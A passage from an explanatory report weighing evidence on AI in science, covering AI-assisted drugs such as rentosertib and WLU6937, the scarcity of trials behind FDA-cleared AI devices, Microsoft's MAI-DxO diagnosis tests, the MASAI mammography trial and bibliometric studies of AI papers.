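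Insilico's *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company took roughly 18 months to get from the target to a molecule ready for formal safety tests. The company says this work usually takes years longer. It then gave the drug to 78 healthy people in a Phase 1 trial and found no serious obstacle to further testing.

The Phase 2a trial, a small early version of Phase 2, enrolled 71 patients at more than 20 sites in China. Doctors randomly assigned them to four groups of about 18. For 12 weeks, three groups took the drug, at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day, and the fourth took a placebo. Patients could continue their usual treatment.

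The trial mainly tested safety. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, which falls as the lungs scar. Forced vital capacity rose by an average of 98.4 mL (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9 mL) in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group.

The difference between those two groups is about 119 mL. If the placebo average was about as uncertain as the high-dose average, the interval for the difference runs from roughly −5 to 242 mL, so the difference could still be due to chance, though only barely. Only 67% of the high-dose patients completed treatment, against 88% on placebo. If the patients who left were doing worse, the results could overstate the drug's benefit. Seven patients stopped because of liver problems, and four of them were also taking nintedanib, an approved drug for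 the disease.

The result is promising, but the trial was too small to prove that the drug works. The result is also rare evidence that AI can find a new target worth testing in patients, since most AI companies have chosen targets biologists already knew.

Insilico's Phase 3 trial should give a much firmer answer. It will compare rentosertib with a placebo for a year in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres. The first patient took the drug in September 2026, and the main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial's registry entry. On that schedule, Phase 3 will take about 37 months, longer than the 30 months or less that Insilico says it needed to get from a target to the start of Phase 1.

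### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib is much closer to approval in the United States, but Nimbus Therapeutics, the American company that discovered it, is reluctant to call it an AI drug. It is a pill for psoriasis, a disease in which the immune system causes scaly patches on the skin. Takeda, a Japanese drug company, now owns the drug.

Takeda has finished two Phase 3 trials of zasocitinib. After 16 weeks, 69–71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11–13% of those on placebo. For every ten patients treated, roughly six got this result because of the drug. The FDA has accepted Takeda's application for priority review and should decide in the first quarter of 2027, according to AIAIAI.FYI. European regulators are also reviewing the drug.

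Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds by combining physics-based simulation with machine learning. The simulations use the forces between atoms to calculate how tightly a molecule should bind to its target. Manso and colleagues would class such simulations as scientific computing, not AI. Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, and Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, told the trade publication PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use", according to AIAIAI.FYI.

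Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, a protein that immune cells use to pass on inflammatory signals. Neither Nimbus nor its software identified TYK2 as a target, and the FDA had approved another TYK2 drug, deucravacitinib, for psoriasis in 2022. Zasocitinib's developers therefore had good reason to expect that blocking TYK2 would help patients, and the difficult part was making a molecule that blocked it well.

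Tummino is in a good position to judge, and had little to gain by playing down the company's technology. Under the strict definition, zasocitinib would qualify only if machine learning did much of the design work. Nobody has published a breakdown of how much of that work came from machine learning, simulation and chemists. Its Phase 3 results are strong evidence for computer-aided drug design in general, but weaker evidence for AI in particular.

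### The Westlake COVID-19 drug

In early September 2026, Chinese media reported that the country's drug regulator had approved the first new drug developed with the help of AI in China. People's Daily's *China aprueba la comercialización del primer fármaco innovador asistido por IA* (2026) describes it as a "Class 1" drug, the Chinese category for entirely new medicines. The drug, code-named WLU6937 (in Chinese, 盐酸伊司特韦), treats mild and moderate COVID-19 in adults. Westlake University in Hangzhou developed it with an affiliated laboratory and company.

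The approval is conditional. Chinese regulators can grant this kind of approval before they have all the evidence they normally want, provided the company later supplies the rest.

Liu (2026), in *我国首款AI辅助创新药获批上市*, a report for China's Science and Technology Daily, includes an unusually specific account of the AI's role from Huang Jing, a professor at Westlake. The team chose the target, a well-known enzyme called 3CLpro that the virus needs in order to copy itself. The search then went as follows:

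1. The team screened a library of 49 billion compounds, each carrying a DNA tag that identifies it. In this kind of screen, chemists mix the compounds with the enzyme, wash away those that don't stick and read the tags of those that do. AI models helped to set the conditions and choose compounds for comparison.
2. The screen produced more than 100 hits. Chemists would traditionally have made and tested them one by one.
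3. An AI model built for this enzyme selected nine of the hits. The chemists made all nine, and six blocked the enzyme strongly.
4. The team chose WLU6937 after judging which molecules would make the best drugs. It spent two more years on optimisation, using each round of experiments to retrain the model that guided the next.

AI therefore ranked the hits and guided their improvement, but did not find the target or design the molecule from scratch. The Chinese reports use the term "AI-assisted", which seems right.

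Whether six out of nine is impressive depends on how many of the other hits would also have worked. If half of them would have, nine picked at random would have about a one in four chance of including at least six that work. If only a fifth would have, the chance would be about three in 1,000. To find out which is closer to the truth, the team would have to make and test a random sample of the hits that the model rejected.

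The team took three and a half years to get from discovery to the end of its clinical trials, which Chinese reports present as fast. That is fast for a new drug, but COVID-19 trials are short because patients usually recover within weeks. Pfizer's chemists first made nirmatrelvir, which blocks the same enzyme, in July 2020, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use about 17 months later, in December 2021. Pfizer had far more money, an emergency that sped up the work and older research on a related virus, so the comparison is uneven, but it still makes it hard to credit AI with the Westlake drug's speed.

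Liu reports no trial results, so the approval is the main public evidence that the drug works. Huang thinks AI has cut the cost of finding drugs but has not yet transformed the whole process, and that most companies still use it for a single early step.

### Failed and discontinued drugs

Several of the best-known AI candidates have failed or been dropped. IntuitionLabs gives the details of most of them:

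| Drug and developer | Condition | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 (Exscientia and Sumitomo) | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Sumitomo stopped it after Phase 1, in 2022 |
| BEN-2293 (BenevolentAI) | Eczema | Safe in a Phase 2a trial of 91 adults, but did not reduce itch or inflammation enough |
| EXS21546 (Exscientia) | Cancer | Exscientia stopped it in 2023, doubting that any dose would be both safe and effective |
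| VRG50635 (Verge Genomics) | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Missed its main efficacy goal in an early trial |
| REC-994 (Recursion) | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Safe in Phase 2, with little evidence of benefit; Recursion dropped it in 2025 |
| SGR-2921 (Schrödinger) | Cancer | Schrödinger stopped it in 2025 after two deaths related to the treatment |
| EXS4318 (Exscientia and Bristol Myers Squibb) | Immune disease | Bristol Myers Squibb dropped it in 2025 while cutting costs |

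DSP-1181 attracted attention in January 2020 as the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. Its developers, Exscientia and Sumitomo, said the exploratory research took less than a year instead of the usual four and a half years. After the drug failed to meet the Phase 1 trial's criteria, Exscientia's chief executive said his company had only designed the molecule and Sumitomo had made the clinical decisions. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* describes the drug's safety profile as favourable and suggests that companies often stop such drugs for reasons unrelated to the molecule, including competition and strategy.

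BEN-2293 and VRG50635 are more informative about AI's limits, because AI helped find the biological idea behind each drug. BenevolentAI's software proposed the target for BEN-2293 from a large map of published medical knowledge. The drug was safe but did not work, which is the usual result when a molecule is sound and its target is wrong. VRG50635 was supposed to lower patients' levels of a blood protein that marks nerve damage, but the levels rose.

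REC-994 shows how hard it can be to score a single trial. The Phase 2 trial showed that the drug was safe, and brain lesions shrank in 50% of high-dose patients, compared with 28% of those on placebo. However, Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reports that there was little evidence that the drug worked, and Recursion's shares fell by more than 10%. Santoro says that the hopeful signs later did not hold up. An analyst working in late 2024 could have counted the trial as a success because of its safety results, while one after May 2025 would probably count the drug as a failure.

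About two thirds of all drugs fail in Phase 2, so a list of failed AI drugs isn't evidence that they are worse than others. Lists of failures, like lists of successes, also depend on what counts as an AI drug. IntuitionLabs includes bemcentinib, a cancer drug whose only stated connection with AI is an association with "computationally driven target discovery". Schrödinger's SGR-2921, like zasocitinib, came mainly from physics-based simulation, so anyone who counts zasocitinib as a success for AI should also count SGR-2921 as a failure.

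### Several "first AI drugs"

As of its last check on 18 November 2026, AIAIAI.FYI had found no FDA approval of an AI-discovered drug. This is correct for new molecules, but it leaves out repurposed drugs. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI used the company's AI tools to search for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19 and proposed baricitinib, an arthritis pill. Large trials later found that it reduced deaths, and the FDA approved it for some hospitalised COVID-19 patients in 2022. The BCG team's definition of an AI-discovered drug includes repurposed ones, so baricitinib has a reasonable claim to be the first that the FDA approved.

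Other drugs have equally reasonable claims, depending on what people mean by "first" and by "AI drug":

| Meaning of "first AI drug" | Best candidate | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| AI-designed molecule in human trials | DSP-1181, 2020 | It never reached patients as a treatment |
| Approved use that AI helped to find | Baricitinib for COVID-19, 2022 | People had invented the drug years earlier |
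| AI-found target and AI-designed molecule with encouraging results in patients | Rentosertib, 2025 | The trial was small, and Phase 3 has only begun |
| New molecule approved after AI-assisted discovery | WLU6937, China, 2026 | AI ranked and refined compounds for a known target, and the approval is conditional |
| New molecule approved by the FDA | Possibly zasocitinib, 2027 | Much of the design work was physics-based simulation |

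Rentosertib would be the most convincing first approval, because AI contributed both the target and the molecule. Its investigators hope for approval three to four years after Phase 3 starts, or around 2030. GB-0895, an asthma antibody from Generate Biomedicines, may be approved sooner. The company used AI to make it bind more tightly and last longer in the body, so that patients need only one injection every six months. Two Phase 3 trials, each planned for 786 people, should produce results between late 2028 and early 2029. But the FDA approved an asthma drug with the same target, TSLP, in 2021, so success would again be evidence that AI can design molecules, not that it can choose targets.

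## Medical diagnosis: authorised devices, simulated cases and randomised trials

Drug companies have to test a new drug in patients before they can sell it, but companies that sell AI for diagnosis usually don't have to show that it helps patients. The field therefore has well over a thousand authorised products and very few trials. A growing number of studies instead test AI on simulated patients or old records, and these have produced the most striking recent results.

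### The FDA's list of AI devices

The FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. Many are programs that analyse scans, for example by marking possible bleeding in the brain. The list had 1,614 devices after its update on 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. Annual authorisations rose from 226 in 2023 to 335 in 2025.

Radiology accounts for 76% of the devices, or 1,164 of the 1,524 on the list at the end of March 2026, according to RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors*. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a study of three decades of authorisations that found the same share. Radiology has the kind of data AI needs, because hospitals store scans digitally in a standard format, usually with a radiologist's written report attached.

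The FDA's list counts authorisations, and one product can appear more than once because a company that makes a major change to a program may need a new authorisation for it. GE HealthCare alone has 130 authorisations. The list doesn't show whether any hospital uses a device. The yearly totals are also uncertain. IntuitionLabs cites an industry analysis that found 295 authorisations in 2025, 40 fewer than the later count. The difference probably arose because the FDA adds some devices to the list months after it authorises them.

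Nearly all of these devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the company to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and if their technology differs, the company must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one.

A company with a program that marks possible bleeding on brain scans might run it on a few hundred old scans, compare the results with radiologists' readings and show that it does about as well as a program the FDA has already cleared. The company doesn't have to show that patients recover better when their hospital uses either program. Another company can then claim equivalence to the new program, and another to that one, without any company in the chain having measured what happened to patients.

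It is sensible not to measure patient outcomes for some devices. A program that sharpens an MRI image or measures a heart chamber does a limited job, and a trial that counted deaths would be enormous and probably uninformative. Patient outcomes matter much more for a program that decides which patients a doctor sees first.

### Few devices have trials behind them

Rawan Abulibdeh of the University of Toronto and colleagues tried to find the trials behind every AI device the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. They started from the FDA's list and a radiology catalogue, then searched for matching entries in the ClinicalTrials.gov register and the PubMed database of medical papers. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* gives the results, which appeared in PLOS Digital Health in August 2026:

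| Evidence | Number | Share of the 1,357 devices |
|---|---|---|
| Devices linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Studies with posted results | 12 | 0.9% |
| Studies of patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

A prospective trial follows patients from the start of the study instead of looking back at old scans. The last row counts studies that measured outcomes such as deaths, illness or hospital readmissions, whether or not the device improved them.

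Radiology has the most devices but very few of the trials. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that only three of the 1,059 radiology devices, or 0.3%, had a registered prospective trial. That leaves 31 trials for the other 298 devices, a rate of about 10%. The three radiology devices with trials are counted separately from the three outcome studies. One possible reason for the gap is that makers of a new radiology program can nearly always find an older, equivalent one.

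The census probably missed some trials, because researchers don't always name the product they are testing and may register a trial elsewhere. But even if it missed three for every one it found, about nine in ten devices would still have no trial. For most devices, nobody has checked whether patients do better, but that doesn't mean the devices don't work.

Abulibdeh and colleagues want the FDA to ask for evidence in stages, as it does for drugs. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, a company would first test its device on a representative set of past cases. Studies in working clinics would follow around the time of clearance, then trials of patient outcomes at several hospitals. Abulibdeh and colleagues think hospitals could act sooner by vetting each tool against local standards and tracking how well it performs.

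### Microsoft's simulated patients

Researchers can test a diagnostic system much faster on cases whose diagnoses they already know. The best-known recent system tested this way is MAI-DxO, which Microsoft first described in 2025. The company published newer results in *Science* on 22 October 2026, along with a post on its own site, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026).

The test used 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and 325 records of emergency department admissions. Earlier tests often gave a model the whole case at once, but here the AI had to gather the information itself. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe how this worked in the first version, which used only the journal cases:

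1. The doctor or AI reads a summary of two or three sentences. One case begins with a 29-year-old woman who has a sore throat and bleeding around a tonsil.
2. They ask questions and order tests. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only what they ask for. If the real doctors never did a particular test, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was a dead end.
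3. They commit to one diagnosis. Another language model, the judge, compares it with the published answer and marks it out of five. Four or more counts as correct, meaning that the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

Using language models as gatekeeper and judge is a weakness, so the researchers had doctors check both. The doctors reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses, flagged eight as possible problems and decided that none had given away the diagnosis. The judge also agreed closely with doctors' own marking. When they disagreed, the doctors usually thought the judge had been too strict.

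MAI-DxO makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to wasteful tests and one checks for mistakes. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, without the panel, pursued a reaction to antibiotics as the cause, ordered a brain scan and gave the wrong diagnosis after $3,431 of tests. The panel asked about hand sanitiser first and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

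The scores in the Science paper, as reported by ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), were:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard (New England Journal of Medicine) | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical (emergency department) | 80% | 47% |

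The comparison depends heavily on what the doctors were allowed to do. In the 2025 version, Microsoft reported that its system was four times as accurate as doctors, who were not allowed to use search engines or any other online source because they might have found the published cases. Lapid (2026), in the Reuters report *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, described the system as more than twice as accurate. Most of the change came from letting doctors look things up, which raised their score on the hard cases from 22% to 36%.

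The doctors were also working alone and outside their specialities. The 2025 version recruited 21 generalists, 17 of them in primary care. They typed their questions into a chat window and spent an average of 12 minutes on each case. A family doctor would normally refer such patients to a specialist, and Nori and colleagues ask whether the fair comparison is with a single doctor or a hospital team. The test can't show AI beating the team that solved the case, because that team's diagnosis counts as the correct answer.

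The gap between MAI-DxO and the doctors was smaller on the emergency cases, which are closer to ordinary medicine, but still very large (33.5 percentage points instead of 47.1). Even if specialist help closed most of that gap, a system that matched a good hospital team could be valuable in places without specialists.

Memorised answers probably don't explain the result. Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 newest journal cases until they had finished designing MAI-DxO. Most of these appeared after the models' training data ended, yet the system did about as well on them as on the older ones.

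The panel contributed less to accuracy than the headlines suggest. In the 2025 tests, o3 alone got 78.6% of the hard cases right with only minimal instructions. Adding the panel raised this to 81.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The panel more clearly reduced the estimated cost of tests, by about 40%, from $7,850 to $4,735 a case. It improved accuracy more for weaker models.

The simulation's biggest omission is probably patients with nothing seriously wrong. None of the journal cases involved a healthy person or a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. A system that suspected a rare disease in everyone might do well on such cases and still send many healthy people for biopsies. The emergency set may not fix this, because it includes only patients who were admitted, and hospitals send many emergency patients home.

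The gatekeeper also answers every question promptly and in clinical language. Real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and sometimes get worse while they wait for a test. The simulation also includes no treatment, so it can't show whether a better diagnosis leads to a better recovery.

Scoring only the final diagnosis can also miss weaker reasoning earlier in a case. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which language models named the final diagnosis well but did worse at differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain the symptoms so far. Doctors use that list to decide which tests to order next. MAI-DxO's panel keeps such a list explicitly, which may be one reason it orders fewer unnecessary tests.

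Microsoft plans to study MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors who evaluate the same patients independently. This should show whether the system can get good information from real people. As EconoTimes describes it, the study will not compare patients' recoveries, and it has no announced start date.

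### Real patients and real doctors

Researchers at the same hospital and Harvard Medical School have already tested an OpenAI reasoning model on real emergency cases, using only the patients' records. They graded its diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was correct or close to correct in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

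These cases are more realistic than the journal's because they included the incomplete information that doctors face early in an emergency. But calling this a "real-world test" is generous, because the hospital had already treated the patients and the model's answers did not affect anyone's care. The model also worked from information that hospital staff had collected and written down.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% for their reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The doctors given GPT-4 mostly failed to benefit from it, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

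Newer models, better training or a different way of offering help might change that. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and raises an alert only when it detects a possible mistake. They compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. According to independent physicians who reviewed the records, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients' later reports of how they felt did not differ significantly between the two groups.

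The Nairobi study is better evidence of benefit than any simulated case because the tool was used in patients' care. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, was a partner in the research, which is a possible conflict of interest. The study found no clear effect on how patients felt. This isn't very surprising, because most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway, and a mistake that harms one patient in several hundred would hardly change the average.

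### The MASAI trial of breast cancer screening

The strongest evidence on AI in diagnosis comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial recruited women in the national screening programme between April 2021 and December 2022 and randomly assigned them to this double reading or to AI-supported reading.

In the AI group, a commercial program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. AusDoc reports that the trial included 105,934 women aged 40 to 74. The final analysis covered 105,915 of them, 53,043 in the AI group and 52,872 in the standard group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

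The trial's first published results covered its benefits for radiologists and early results for patients. AI-supported screening needed 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. The reduction in readings would have been 50% if only one radiologist had read each mammogram, but two still read some of them.

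Finding more cancers isn't enough to show that screening works better, and reading fewer mammograms twice could have led radiologists to miss dangerous ones. Gommers and colleagues address this in the final results, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Lancet, January 2026), by counting interval cancers. These are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. Some are tumours that the radiologists missed, and others grew quickly after the mammogram.

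The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 without it (about 93 women), according to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026).

### Whether AI reduced interval cancers by 12%

The AI group's rate was 12% lower, a difference of 11 women out of more than 100,000, and chance alone can easily produce a difference of that size. Many press reports nevertheless presented it as an effect of AI. AusDoc put it in a headline, and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) reported that AI-assisted screening had achieved a 12% reduction.

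For two small counts in large groups, a good approximation to the 95% confidence interval is:

```
ratio = (82 / 53,043) / (93 / 52,872) = 0.88

95% interval = 0.88 × e^(±1.96 √(1/82 + 1/93)) = 0.65 to 1.18
```

This matches the trial's reported interval. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in interval cancers to an 18% increase, so the trial did not establish a 12% reduction, or any reduction. It would have needed more than a million women to have a good chance of detecting a true 12% reduction.

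MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether the new method was no more than slightly worse than the old one, rather than to show a reduction. In such a trial, researchers decide in advance how much worse would be acceptable, and the new method passes only if the entire confidence interval falls within that margin. AI-supported screening passed, so the margin must have allowed for an increase of at least 18%.

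Press reports made the trial's result seem weaker than it was. Swedish radiologists using the AI can do 44% fewer readings, and the trial provides good evidence that this does not cause a large rise in missed cancers. In a country with too few radiologists, that would be reason enough to use the AI. But the saving depends on how many radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the United States, usually only one does, so there is no routine second reading to save.

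### More cancers found, and the problem of overdiagnosis

The trial also compared sensitivity and specificity, the two standard measures of a diagnostic test:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the test detects. In MASAI, it is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers.
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears.

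Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so about 790 women in each had a false alarm.

The sensitivity figures and the interval cancers together give the approximate number of cancers that screening found:

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
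| All cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, which leaves 65 extra cancers. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group. Chance could explain some of the difference but is unlikely to explain all of it.

Many of the 65 may be cancers that AI helped radiologists find early. Similar tumours in the standard group would keep growing unnoticed until the next mammogram found them. Earlier treatment might benefit some of the women whose cancers were found early.

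Others may be cases of overdiagnosis, in which screening finds a cancer that would never have caused harm. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that the woman will die of something else first. Doctors usually can't tell which ones these are, so she may have surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry for no benefit. Overdiagnosis already occurs with ordinary mammography, and a more sensitive method could add to it.

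Sensitivity can't separate early detection from overdiagnosis because it counts every cancer found at screening as a success. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and AI had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%, more than two thirds of the improvement the trial measured.

AusDoc reports that the AI group had 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes and 21% fewer large ones. This is somewhat reassuring, because it is what one would expect if AI were catching dangerous tumours earlier. But these are subsets of the 93 and 82 interval cancers, so the counts are small enough that a 27% fall could still be due to chance.

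Later screening rounds could help show whether the 65 extra cancers were found early or overdiagnosed. If AI found them early, radiologists should find about 65 fewer cancers in the AI group than in the standard group over the following years. If the standard group never catches up, most of the extra cancers were probably overdiagnosed. This test works only if both groups are screened the same way from then on, and Swedish clinics may not want to wait that long before offering AI to everyone.

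## Papers, citations and national productivity

A trial like MASAI measures the effect of one AI system in one kind of clinic. To measure AI's effect on science as a whole, researchers need records that cover every field, and the most complete ones list papers and citations. Counting these is a poor way to measure progress, since a paper may contain a major discovery or almost nothing. But scientists publish millions of papers a year, enough to reveal patterns that no list of discoveries would show.

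### Scientists who use AI publish more

The largest analysis of the natural sciences is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in Nature in 2026 by Hao, Xu and colleagues. It covers 41.3 million papers published since 1980 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to recognise from a title and abstract whether the research had used AI. Tested against a sample labelled by experts, the model scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed papers and false alarms. It identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75% of the total.

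This definition of AI is broad. The most common methods included support vector machines and principal component analysis, which Manso and colleagues would class as traditional statistics, not AI.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who didn't, and received 4.84 times more citations. Junior scientists who used AI took an average of 7.33 years to lead a project, compared with 8.70 years for the others.

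These gains depend heavily on how the team counted. An earlier version of the study, *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), reported only 67% more papers, but a head start of four years instead of 1.37. It classified 1.07 million papers as using AI, more than three times as many as the final version did.

Some of the difference in output could also appear if AI had no effect. Suppose that half of all scientists write one paper a year and half write five, and that 2% of papers use AI, whoever writes them. A scientist with one paper has a 2% chance of using AI that year, and a scientist with five has a 9.6% chance. If one AI paper is enough to count a scientist as a user, users will be disproportionately prolific scientists and will publish about 48% more papers on average than non-users.

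Hao and colleagues found that the advantage persisted among scientists who published steadily for several years, and among those with similar early careers. This partly answers the objection, but as with AlphaFold2's users, matching can't remove hidden differences such as funding. The team acknowledges that it can't fully establish cause and effect.

### AI papers cover less ground

The same study found that AI papers are less varied than others. A second language model turned each title and abstract into 768 numbers, which act as coordinates, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together. For a batch of papers, the team found the average position and measured the distance from there to the farthest paper:

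```
c = (1/n) Σ pᵢ
knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖
```

Here n is the number of papers in the batch, pᵢ is the position of paper i and c is the average position. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers than for others. AI papers covered a narrower range in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields.

Hao and colleagues describe this as a 4.63% contraction in the topics that scientists study, but their comparison doesn't establish that. They compared AI papers with other papers, not science with AI and science without it. If scientists write AI papers on a narrow range of topics in addition to everything they would have written anyway, science covers at least as many topics as before. The range shrinks only if AI draws scientists away from other topics.

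That may be happening, because scientists used AI most on topics with abundant data. A topic's funding priority and earlier impact made almost no difference to how much they used it. This fits Agrawal and colleagues' prediction about data-rich fields.

Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same earlier work cite each other 22% less often when that work used AI. They call these groups "lonely crowds", in which researchers gather around a popular result without building on one another's work, and sometimes duplicate it. But a widely useful tool would produce the same pattern. A plant biologist and a cancer researcher may both cite AlphaFold2 and have no reason to cite each other. Indeed, the papers that cite a typical AI paper cover a slightly wider range of topics than those that cite a typical non-AI paper.

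### Fields differ in citations and retractions

Counts of papers that mention AI can be misleading. According to *Quo Vadis?* (2026), the number of papers in the Nature journals that refer to AI rose more than seventyfold between 2015 and 2025, to over 16,000 a year. Some of those papers discuss AI without using it.

In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) distinguished works that used AI from those that only mentioned it, across 46 fields, including the social sciences and humanities. They used a language model to extract the sentences about methods from the abstracts of 227.9 million works published from 1960 to 2024, then decide whether any of the methods was AI. Among works that described a method, the share using AI had reached 10.7% in the physical sciences and engineering, 4.4% in the life sciences, 3.8% in the health sciences and 2.8% in the social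 sciences and humanities by 2024.

The true shares are probably higher, because abstracts often don't mention AI use. When the team read the methods sections of about 348,000 articles from the journal PLOS One, the share identified as using AI rose from 2.1% to 7.6%. Hao and colleagues also relied on titles and abstracts, so some of their "non-AI" papers presumably used AI.

Castro-Torres and colleagues found that AI research is concentrated on a few topics. In most fields, the five most common topics accounted for about 20 percentage points more of the AI papers than of other papers. AI papers were also more likely to receive at least one citation within three years.

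Journals retracted AI papers at a higher rate than other papers in about 28 of the 46 fields. These included every field in the social sciences and humanities and every health field except veterinary science, but only four of the 17 in the physical sciences and engineering. Retractions are still rare. In dentistry, journals retracted 0.92 of every 1,000 AI papers and 0.44 of every 1,000 others. Education had the widest gap, at 12.3 per 1,000.

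The pattern may have to do with expertise. Physicists and engineers help to develop AI methods, while most fields with large gaps adopt methods developed elsewhere, so reviewers in those fields may miss more mistakes. Publishers also sometimes retract hundreds of papers at once after uncovering organised fraud. If fraudsters favour AI as a topic, we can learn little from the higher rates about honest researchers who use AI.

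The citation advantage also varies. Tan, Chen and Bu (2026), in *Translating AI into scientific impact*, studied 12.8 million papers outside computer science, all from 360 institutions with a record in AI research. Papers that cited at least one AI paper received about 6.5% more citations over five years than similar papers that cited none. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers received 99% more citations a year than other papers. Much of the gap between the two estimates probably arises because Tan and colleagues adjusted for field, year, team size and the first author's record, and because citing an AI paper is a much weaker sign of involvement with AI than using it.

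The 6.5% average also covers fields with opposite results. Papers that cited any AI paper tended to receive more citations in engineering, philosophy and sociology, but fewer in several other fields. In engineering, economics and materials science, papers with a larger share of AI references tended to receive fewer citations. Stanford HAI lists materials science among the fields with the clearest AI breakthroughs, so citations may be a poor guide to where AI has produced results.

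### How AI papers can be both narrower and more novel

Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared 697,551 AI papers with 430,165 others and found that the AI papers were more novel. This seems to contradict the evidence of narrowing, but the teams measured different things:

| Team | What they measured | AI papers compared with others |
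|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | How widely a batch of papers is spread across topics | 4.63% less |
| Castro-Torres and colleagues | Share of papers in the five most common topics | About 20 points higher in most fields |
| Ding and colleagues | Whether a paper's references combine journals that are rarely cited together | 16.1 points more likely to be in the top tenth |
| Ding and colleagues | Whether a paper introduces a phrase that later papers reuse | 5.0 points more likely |

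The first two rows describe groups of papers and the last two describe individual papers. If 100 teams each publish a paper on using an image classifier to detect skin cancer, each paper may score as novel because it cites an unusual combination of computer vision and dermatology journals. But all 100 papers are about the same thing, so as a group they cover a very narrow range of topics.

Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the result for references may be partly or even largely mechanical when scientists apply an existing AI tool, because they have to cite both the tool and their own field. Castro-Torres and colleagues' data are consistent with this. Almost 75% of AI papers cite computer science, compared with under 30% of others, but AI papers are generally no more likely to cite other outside fields. Much of the apparent novelty may therefore come from the single combination of computer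 science and the author's own subject.

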